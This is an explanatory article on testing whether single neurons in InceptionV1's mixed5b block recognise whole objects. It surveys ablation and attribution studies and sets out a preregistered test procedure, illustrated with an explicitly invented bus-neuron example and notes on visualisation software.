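No published study appears to have removed mixed5b neurons one at a time and reported the effect of each. In the closest experiment, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (*How Important Is a Neuron?*, 2018) removed neurons from an ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet. They considered nearly 5,500 neurons across the inception blocks, including those in mixed5b, but did not report the results by block.

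They ranked the neurons by a measure called conductance. Starting from a black image, they gradually brightened it until it became the photograph, and calculated how much of the resulting rise in the class score passed through each neuron. In mixed5b, where the logits are linear, this has a simple form:

conductance = weight × (average activation on the photograph − average activation on the black image)

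For these neurons, conductance therefore equals the loss from replacing the activation with its value on a black image. If that value is zero, conductance also equals the loss from zero ablation.

Across 100 photographs, removing an average of 3.7 neurons was enough to change the network's answer. Only three photographs needed more than ten removals, and the maximum was 16. Many ImageNet classes are very similar, so these low counts don't necessarily mean that each answer depends on a handful of neurons. If the score for husky is only 0.5 higher than the score for Eskimo dog, removing one neuron that responds to fur colour may reverse the order without affecting the network's ability to recognise a dog.

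Another experiment by Dhamdhere and colleagues supports this caution. They trained simple classifiers on a few of the neurons with the highest conductance. Five neurons were enough to distinguish between very different objects (matchsticks, meerkats, ruffed grouse, cheeseburgers and toasters) with 88% accuracy. Similar objects required more neurons. For five types of water vessel, accuracy with five neurons was only 49%, and it took 20 neurons to reach 79%. They chose the neurons from all the inception blocks, so the result doesn't show how many mixed5b neurons each task would need.

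A neuron's activation alone barely predicted how much the class score dropped when the neuron was removed. The correlation was .07, compared with .79 for conductance. This is partly because a strongly active neuron may lower the predicted class's logit, in which case removing the neuron raises it.

Olah reports in a set of slides that removing the neuron for a right-facing head and neck from InceptionV1's dog-head circuit causes the network to misclassify animals that face right. If left-facing animals are unaffected, this is good evidence that the network uses the neuron for one orientation, because removing a general fur detector should affect both. The slides give no accuracy figures, and the circuit is in the middle of the network, before mixed5b. A mixed5b neuron that combines both orientations would contribute to the scores of animals facing either way, so removing it should not cause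 such a one-sided loss.

Single mixed5b neurons may matter less than the bed and waterfall neurons in AlexNet because of dropout. Zhou and colleagues added dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing half its neurons at each training step. The largest loss that removing one neuron caused in any class then became much smaller, and far fewer neurons in the layer matched a human concept. Dropout on mixed5b's averages should have a similar effect. This is an inference from another network, but anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can check it with the logit formula.

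### Redundant neurons

Even if removing a neuron has only a small effect, what it detects may still be important, because other neurons may detect it too. Suppose three mixed5b neurons each recognise whole buses and add 1.5 to the lead of school bus over greenhouse. All the other neurons together subtract 2.5, so the lead is 2.

| Bus neurons removed | Lead of school bus | Probability of school bus | Answer |
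|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | .88 | School bus |
| 1 | 0.5 | .62 | School bus |
| 2 | −1 | .27 | Greenhouse |
| 3 | −2.5 | .08 | Greenhouse |

Removing any one of the neurons causes no error, but removing any two causes an error. The effects on the logit still add up exactly, since removing each neuron lowers it by 1.5. Redundancy in mixed5b therefore hides a neuron's contribution when we measure accuracy, but not when we measure logits. But if 30 neurons shared the same evidence, each would contribute only 0.15, and the effect of removing one on the logit would also look negligible.

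Experiments on other networks show the same pattern. In a network with only 30 hidden neurons, trained on handwritten digits, Meyes and colleagues found that removing two neurons together did more damage than the total from removing each separately. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) removed neurons cumulatively from small image classifiers, in order of how much information each carried about the classes. Within a layer, removing the least informative neurons first generally did less harm than removing neurons in random order, although removing single neurons had suggested that informative neurons were no more important than others.

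A common way to choose a group of neurons is greedy ablation, which repeatedly removes the neuron whose removal most reduces accuracy on a chosen class. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, Zhou and colleagues found that five such removals lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28% on average, and ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference. Random groups are an essential comparison because removing enough neurons of any kind will reduce accuracy on every class.

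Greedy ablation finds the neurons that a class depends on, but these may detect different things. To find out whether mixed5b has several copies of a bus neuron, the group removed should consist of neurons that pass the same tests on altered photographs. Otherwise, removing a window neuron, a wheel neuron and a road neuron could produce the same loss as removing three whole-bus neurons.

Shapley values can divide credit among redundant neurons. They come from game theory, where they are used to share a reward among players. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) start from the full network, remove neurons in a random order, and record how much performance falls at each removal. A neuron's Shapley value is the average fall when it is removed, taken over many orders.

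Suppose a network recognises 80% of buses if it has at least one of two bus neurons, and none if it has neither. Removing either neuron alone causes no loss, so single ablation gives both a score of zero. If the neurons are removed in a random order, whichever of the two is removed last causes the full loss of 80 percentage points. Each is last half the time, so each has a Shapley value of 40 percentage points.

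Ghorbani and Zou used mean ablation to estimate these values for all 17,216 filters before the logits in Inception v3. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. A few neurons are therefore critical to that network's overall accuracy. But ranking by overall accuracy favours neurons that help with many classes, such as ones that detect a common texture, over a neuron that recognises only buses. The same method could rank neurons by their effect on accuracy for the three bus classes instead.

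### What a large effect leaves open

Removing a neuron can greatly reduce accuracy on the bus classes even if the neuron doesn't detect buses. Zhou and colleagues found a neuron in their ImageNet AlexNet that responded to trade signs on a white background. Removing it mainly reduced accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Someone who looked only at the drop in accuracy for ambulances could have mistaken it for an ambulance neuron. Dhamdhere and colleagues likewise found a neuron in GoogLeNet's mixed4c that responded to red areas and was important for photographs with several different labels.

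Ablation can also improve accuracy for some classes. When Meyes and colleagues removed a neuron from the digit network, overall accuracy fell by 25.4 percentage points, but accuracy for the digit 5 rose by 5.7. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that removing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz improved an audio model's recognition of country and pop. In mixed5b, removing a neuron helps the right class if the neuron adds more to a rival class's logit than to the right class's. If removing a bus neuron improved accuracy for greenhouses, that would show only that the neuron had sometimes supported the wrong answer, not that it had helped to recognise greenhouses.

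The choice of test photographs also affects how important a neuron appears. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng zeroed neurons and found that weak responses can add up. If a mixed5b neuron has an average activation of 4 on 300 bus photographs and 0.1 on 99,700 others, its activations total 1,200 on the bus photographs and 9,970 on the rest. Most of the total change in the logits from zeroing it would then come from photographs without buses, although few of those small changes would alter the network's answer.

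Li and Janson describe counterfactual ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its value on a matched input that lacks the relevant information. This can help to connect the effect to the object. For a bus neuron, the matched input could be the same road without the bus. Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 with the bus and 2.8 without it, and each unit adds 1 to the lead. Zero ablation would reduce the lead by 3, but counterfactual ablation would reduce it by only 0.2, because most of the neuron's contribution comes from the road. If the activation without the bus were 0.1, the bus would account for nearly all of the contribution. Even then, the neuron might need only the windows, so the matched photographs should also include a bus with its windows covered.

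### Raising the activation

In the reverse test, researchers raise a neuron's activation for a photograph without the object and check whether the network's answer moves towards that object. Bau and colleagues ran the most vivid version of this test on an image generator trained on pictures of churches. When they raised the activation of 20 door neurons over a building, the generator drew a door in a size and style that suited the building. Doing the same over a tree or the sky almost never produced a door. Removing 20 tree neurons reduced the area covered by trees by about half.

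This is good evidence that those neurons help the generator produce doors and trees, but InceptionV1 is a classifier, so its neurons respond to objects already in the picture.

Bau and colleagues also studied adversarial attacks on their VGG-16 classifier. One attack, which made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, lowered the activations of neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those for beds, heads and sofas. Over 1,000 attacked images, the neurons that changed most were those that were most important for the original class and the false one. Raised activations in object neurons therefore coincide with a false answer, but the attack also changes many other neurons.

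In mixed5b, researchers can raise one neuron alone, and the effect on a logit is again exact:

change in logit = weight × increase in average activation

Almost any neuron will change the network's answer if its activation is set high enough, as long as its class weights differ, so the increase has to stay within the range that the neuron reaches on real photographs. Suppose a bus neuron is silent in a photograph with no bus, and the school bus logit is 3 below the greenhouse logit. If each unit of the neuron's average activation adds 1 to the school bus logit relative to greenhouse, that average would have to rise above 3 to change the answer. If photographs of buses often produce an average of 4, the neuron can change the answer to school bus within its normal range. If they never produce more than 1, it can't do so alone, and setting it to 10 would only show what happens at an activation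 that no photograph produces.

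## A test procedure for a single mixed5b neuron

Judging a mixed5b neuron requires evidence from photographs, altered images, class weights and ablation, because no single method tests all four criteria. The order matters too, because anyone who sees the results before deciding what the neuron is supposed to detect can nearly always find a description that fits.

### Fixing the network

The tester first chooses one trained copy of InceptionV1 and records the source of its weights, the block's name in that copy and how the copy scales pixel values. Any published claim should include these details along with the neuron's number. OpenAI's *Microscope* gives every neuron its own link partly to avoid confusion over which of "the five versions of InceptionV1" people mean.

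A few photographs are enough to confirm that the layer is the right one. For each photograph, averaging every neuron's activations over the grid and then applying the class weights and biases should reproduce the network's own logits to within rounding error. The predicted classes should also fit the photographs, which rules out a shifted label list.

The next step is to run all the photographs through the network once and save the 1,024 averages for each. For the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, the table of averages takes up about 205 megabytes. Ablating a mixed5b neuron on these photographs then needs only arithmetic on the table.

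### Choosing neurons

A random sample shows how common whole-object neurons are, while a search for promising candidates is more likely to find one if any exist. The two sets of results should be reported separately, because hand-picked neurons aren't representative of the rest of the block.

If 50 neurons drawn at random all fail the test, mixed5b could still contain nearly 60 whole-object neurons, since a sample of 50 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. A small random sample can therefore show that such neurons are uncommon, but not that there are none.

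Sampling each branch separately is worthwhile because a plain random sample of 50 neurons would include only about six from the 5×5 branch, which takes input from the widest area of mixed5a's output. If the sample includes extra neurons from that branch, estimates for the whole block must weight each branch by its number of neurons.

### Writing the hypothesis

The tester uses ImageNet's training photographs to form the hypothesis and keeps the validation photographs for testing it. The tester looks at several diverse visualisations of the neuron and at photographs from its whole range of activations. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) points out that nearly every interpretability method relies on the images that excite a feature most. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov instead took photographs from various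 activation levels. These photographs usually agreed with the visualisations, which were often too abstract to interpret alone.

The hypothesis should name the object and the most likely alternatives, as in "This neuron responds to school buses, minibuses and trolleybuses seen from any side, and not to trams, lorries, rows of windows or empty roads." Naming the alternatives determines which altered images to make. It also stops the tester from quietly widening "bus" to "large vehicle" if the neuron turns out to respond to lorries too.

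The tester writes down and dates the hypothesis and the cut-offs before looking at any test results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists such preregistration among the reforms that psychology adopted after many of its findings failed to replicate. The paper exempts exploratory work from its statistical framework, so the tester can browse photographs freely at this stage, as long as none of them are reused in the test.

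### Setting the cut-offs

The activation threshold comes from the training photographs. A simple rule is to use the highest threshold that 90% of the bus photographs still exceed. If more than 10% of them don't activate the neuron at all, no such threshold exists and the neuron fails on sensitivity straight away.

The altered images need a common scale, which the retained response provides:

retained response = (average for altered images − average for photographs without buses) ÷ (average for intact buses − average for photographs without buses)

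A value of 100% means that the alteration made no difference, and 0% means that the neuron responds no more than it does to an ordinary photograph without a bus. The following cut-offs are reasonable, though somewhat arbitrary:

| Criterion | Requirement for a complete object recogniser |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Recall of at least .80 on new photographs, for each bus class and each main viewpoint |
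| Specificity | Precision of at least .80, after checking false alarms by eye |
| Configuration | Retained response of at most 50% when patches are shuffled, at least 80% when the same patches stay in order with visible seams, and at most 25% for any part alone |
| Causal role | Mean ablation reduces the lead of the best bus class over the strongest other class by at least 10% |

The required precision of .80 is strict because only 150 of the validation photographs come from the three bus classes. A lower threshold might be defensible, but not if someone chooses it after seeing that the neuron falls short of .80.

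### Running the tests

The test begins with the validation photographs. The tester divides the range of activations into ten bands of equal width, draws the same number of photographs from each, and asks people to label them without knowing the activations. To estimate precision, the tester weights each band's result by the total number of photographs in that band. If 90% of the 200 photographs in a high band show buses, but only 10% of the 2,000 in a lower band do, the unweighted average is 50%, while the true share across both bands is 380 ÷ 2,200, or about 17%.

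The next step is to alter photographs of buses by covering parts of the bus, showing parts alone, shuffling patches or swapping the background. The photographs should span all levels of activation, and the buses should be large enough for the cuts to pass through them.

Only then read the class weights. If testers see a high weight for "school bus" earlier, they may start seeing buses in unclear photographs.

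The last step is ablation. The experimenter removes the neuron alone, then together with other neurons that respond to the same things. The experimenter selects this group using the training photographs and, for comparison, also removes random groups of the same size with similar average activations.

### What to compare the neuron with

If a neuron keeps 60% of its response after shuffling, that figure is hard to interpret alone, so the procedure should also run the same tests on an output, some random directions, an earlier neuron and a sparse autoencoder direction.

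The matching output logit shows how well the whole network does. For buses, the score is the highest of the three bus logits minus the photograph's average logit over all classes. If this score also has low precision at a recall of .90, the neuron's low precision counts less against it. If shuffling barely affects the score either, the network may have little use for neurons that depend on the arrangement.

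Random directions show how well an arbitrary combination of mixed5b's neurons would score. Rescaling the neurons to have equal spread first keeps a few with large activations from dominating. The fraction of random directions that score at least as high as the neuron gives a p-value, an estimate of how often chance would produce such a score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that with B random draws the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (B + 1), so 20 draws can give a p-value below .05.

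Beating random directions is still a weak test, because the paper also warns that an effect can be large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. For mixed5b, a useful randomised network keeps the trained weights up to and including mixed5a and gives mixed5b new random weights. If some of the random filters detect buses nearly as well as the trained neuron, most of that neuron's selectivity comes from mixed5a.

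A similar comparison is with the best bus neuron in mixed4e, two blocks earlier, found by searching all 832 neurons in that block. If it does as well as the mixed5b neuron, the mixed5b neuron may only be passing on the earlier neuron's response. This test could be harder to pass for animal neurons, since Bozoukov's features in mixed4d and mixed4e already seemed specific to species.

Finally, the tester should compare the neuron with a sparse autoencoder direction to see whether a combination of neurons represents the object better than any one neuron does. The direction should come from an autoencoder trained on all of mixed5b, because Gorton found features spread across branches in earlier blocks. This comparison takes the most computation. Bozoukov trained each autoencoder on about a billion activation vectors, and used the same weights to encode and decode them to reduce dead features.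 As with neurons, the tester should choose the direction on training photographs and fix it before the test.

### Correcting for a search of 1,024 neurons

If a test wrongly passes 5% of neurons, about 51 of the 1,024 in mixed5b will pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study of this problem, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places tested.

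A mixed5b study needs to correct for multiple comparisons according to how many neurons it tests on the validation photographs. If it uses the training photographs to pick one neuron and tests only that neuron on the validation photographs, it needs no correction. If it tests 20 candidates, it needs to correct for 20. If it uses the same photographs to find the best neuron and to test it, it needs to correct for all 1,024 neurons in the block.

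The most common method is the Bonferroni correction. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) explains that this correction lowers the significance threshold according to the number of tests. For 1,024 neurons, a threshold of .05 becomes .05 ÷ 1,024, or about .00005. A test that uses random directions needs at least 20,479 of them to reach a p-value that low.

It takes far fewer draws to repeat the whole search on random directions. Rotate the block at random so that it has 1,024 new directions, find the best bus direction among them, and record its score. After 99 rotations:

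p = (1 + number of rotations whose best direction scores at least as high as the neuron) ÷ 100

This compares the best result of one search with the best results of others. If the tester also searched through many objects before choosing buses, they have to repeat that search for each rotation.

A survey that lists all promising neurons can use a less strict method that limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings in the list. At a rate of 10%, a list of 40 neurons would contain about four false findings on average. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies this kind of control to sparse autoencoder features, where it is needed more because there are many more features than neurons to search.

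These corrections make it less likely that a neuron's connection with buses is a coincidence, but they don't make the neuron any better at recognising objects.

### From results to a verdict

| Verdict | Photographs across the range | Altered images | Class weights and ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neuron | Several unrelated subjects above the threshold | Each subject activates the neuron alone, and they share no part or texture that explains the response | Weights often high for unrelated classes |
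| Complete recogniser | Passes on recall and precision | Needs the arrangement, but not the usual background or any single part | Removing it alone reduces the lead by at least 10% |
| One of several redundant detectors | Passes on recall and precision | Same as for a complete recogniser | Small effect alone, but at least 10% for a group that passes the same tests |
| Part detector | False alarms contain the same part | Responds to the part alone, and stops when the part is covered or cut up | Any |
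| Texture or background detector | False alarms share a surface or a setting | Texture: survives cuts through the parts. Background: survives removal of the object | Any |

A neuron that fails on the altered images can't be a complete recogniser, however large its ablation effect.

Some neurons will fit none of the rows. One might need windows above wheels but fire for trams and lorries as often as for buses, which would suggest that it recognises large vehicles. Testing that new hypothesis requires new photographs. If two verdicts fit equally well, the result should include both, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends when the evidence can't single out one explanation.

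### An invented bus neuron

The neuron in this example and its results are invented. A tester searches the training photographs and finds a mixed5b neuron that looks like an excellent bus detector, because 82 of the 100 photographs that activate it most contain buses. The tester writes down the hypothesis that the neuron recognises whole buses, sets the cut-offs described above, and then moves on to the validation photographs.

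The neuron passes on sensitivity. It fires for 137 of the 150 buses, a recall of .91, and does well on all three classes (47 of 50 school buses, 46 trolleybuses and 44 minibuses) and on every main viewpoint.

But the neuron also fires for 997 of the other 49,850 photographs. That is only 2% of them, but it brings precision down to 137 ÷ 1,134, or .12. In a random sample of 100 false alarms, six contain an unlabelled bus. If that rate holds for all 997, about 60 are hits and precision rises to .17, still far below .80. Most of the rest show greenhouses, glass office blocks, trams and window blinds.

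This could be a polysemantic neuron, but greenhouses and buses do have rows of panes in common. The altered images help to decide:

| Image | Average activation | Retained response |
|---|---|---|
| Intact bus | 3.20 | 100% |
| Bus in a 3×3 grid of patches, in order, with seams | 3.05 | 95% |
| The same patches, shuffled | 2.90 | 90% |
| Bus in a 14×14 grid of patches, shuffled | 2.30 | 70% |
| Lake in a 14×14 grid of patches, shuffled | 0.35 | 5% |
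| Bus with its windows covered | 0.80 | 20% |
| Sheet of repeated panes, with no bus | 2.75 | 85% |
| Bus pasted onto a lake | 3.05 | 95% |
| Road with no bus | 0.35 | 5% |

Photographs without buses have an average activation of 0.20, which is the zero point for the last column.

The road makes almost no difference to the response, so this is not a background detector. The 3×3 shuffle breaks up the bus, but the neuron keeps 90% of its response, so it depends little on how the parts are arranged. Covering the windows removes most of the response, as it would for a part detector. However, 70% of the response survives the 14×14 shuffle, whose patches are only 16 pixels wide, small enough to cut through most panes. The neuron therefore seems to need the repeated light and dark pattern of glazing rather than complete windows.

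The shuffled lake tests whether the neuron is responding to the seams between patches. Shuffling small square patches leaves a grid of edges, which might activate a neuron that detects glazing, as panes would. The lake hardly activates the neuron, so the seams are not producing the response. The tester also covers the panes in the greenhouses and office blocks that caused false alarms, and the response falls there too. One texture therefore explains both the response to buses and the false alarms, so there is no need to call the neuron polysemantic.

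With the row's average subtracted, the neuron's weight is about 0.30 for each bus class, 0.25 for greenhouse and 0.20 for a typical rival such as a tram. Mean ablation lowers its average activation on buses by about 3.0, which lowers the bus logits by 0.90 and the rival's by 0.60. The bus lead therefore shrinks by only 5%, from 6.0 to 5.7, and only one of the 150 answers changes.

Eleven other neurons in the block respond to glazing in the same way. Removing all 12 reduces the lead by 2.4, or 40%, compared with 0.2 for random groups of 12. These neurons are redundant detectors of glazing, which the network uses as evidence for buses. Someone who skipped the altered images could easily mistake them for redundant bus neurons.

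The comparisons fit this reading. At the same recall, the bus logit has a precision of .75, and the 3×3 shuffle leaves 60% of the logit's response. The network is therefore more specific than this neuron and depends more on arrangement. The best mixed4e neuron has a precision of .09. A sparse autoencoder direction spread over many neurons has a higher precision, .40, but is still below the cut-off. None of 99 random directions matches the neuron (p = .01), so its connection with buses is unlikely to be due to chance.

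The verdict is "texture evidence for buses". The neuron detects a surface pattern, and its class weights make that pattern count slightly more towards buses than towards competing classes. Its high recall is consistent with this verdict because nearly every bus has windows.

### Software that still works

Most of the procedure needs only PyTorch or another library that can run the network and return mixed5b's activations. Specialised software is needed mainly for the visualisations used to form the hypothesis, and much of that software is old.

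Lucid, which produced many of the published images of InceptionV1, is no longer maintained. Its owners have archived it and last changed the code in February 2023, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Lucid does not support TensorFlow 2, according to its readme, and Google Colab, the online notebook service where many people used it, no longer offers TensorFlow 1. Running Lucid now requires either an old TensorFlow installation or a modified copy of Lucid.

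Lucent, its PyTorch counterpart, is the easier choice. It can load InceptionV1 and visualise a neuron in a few lines of code, and Bozoukov used it in 2025. But ecosyste.ms' *Lucent* page describes it as "pre-alpha" and dates the last code change to 21 March 2025. The latest packaged release on piwheels' *torch-lucent* page, version 0.1.8, is from May 2021. Newer versions of PyTorch and the image library kornia have broken the original Lucent in Colab, and at least one separate copy exists to fix this. Tom Lieberum maintains another version, which users install directly from GitHub. He describes the project as under active development in *Welcome to Lucent's documentation!*, but the statement is undated.

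Ready-made images are enough for a first look. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* has pictures of every neuron from mixed3a to mixed5b. OpenAI built Microscope to provide such images because visualising whole networks can take hundreds of hours of GPU time. The Microscope announcement was still online in August 2026, but some links to individual neurons may no longer work, so a published claim should include its own copies of the images.

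A recent replacement is Akanksha Devkar's Inception V1 Microscope, which Hugging Face hosts along with a downloadable dataset. It was running in August 2026 and covers 5,804 neurons, the same number that Lucid's copy of InceptionV1 has from the first layer to mixed5b. For each neuron it shows a synthesised image and the ten photographs with the highest activations, which are enough to form a hypothesis but not to test it.

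Youngjin Shin's interactive playground, also called *Feature Visualization*, covers more than 1,500 units of InceptionV1. It includes single channels, combinations of units and class logits, so readers may be able to view a neuron's visualisation next to that of the matching logit.
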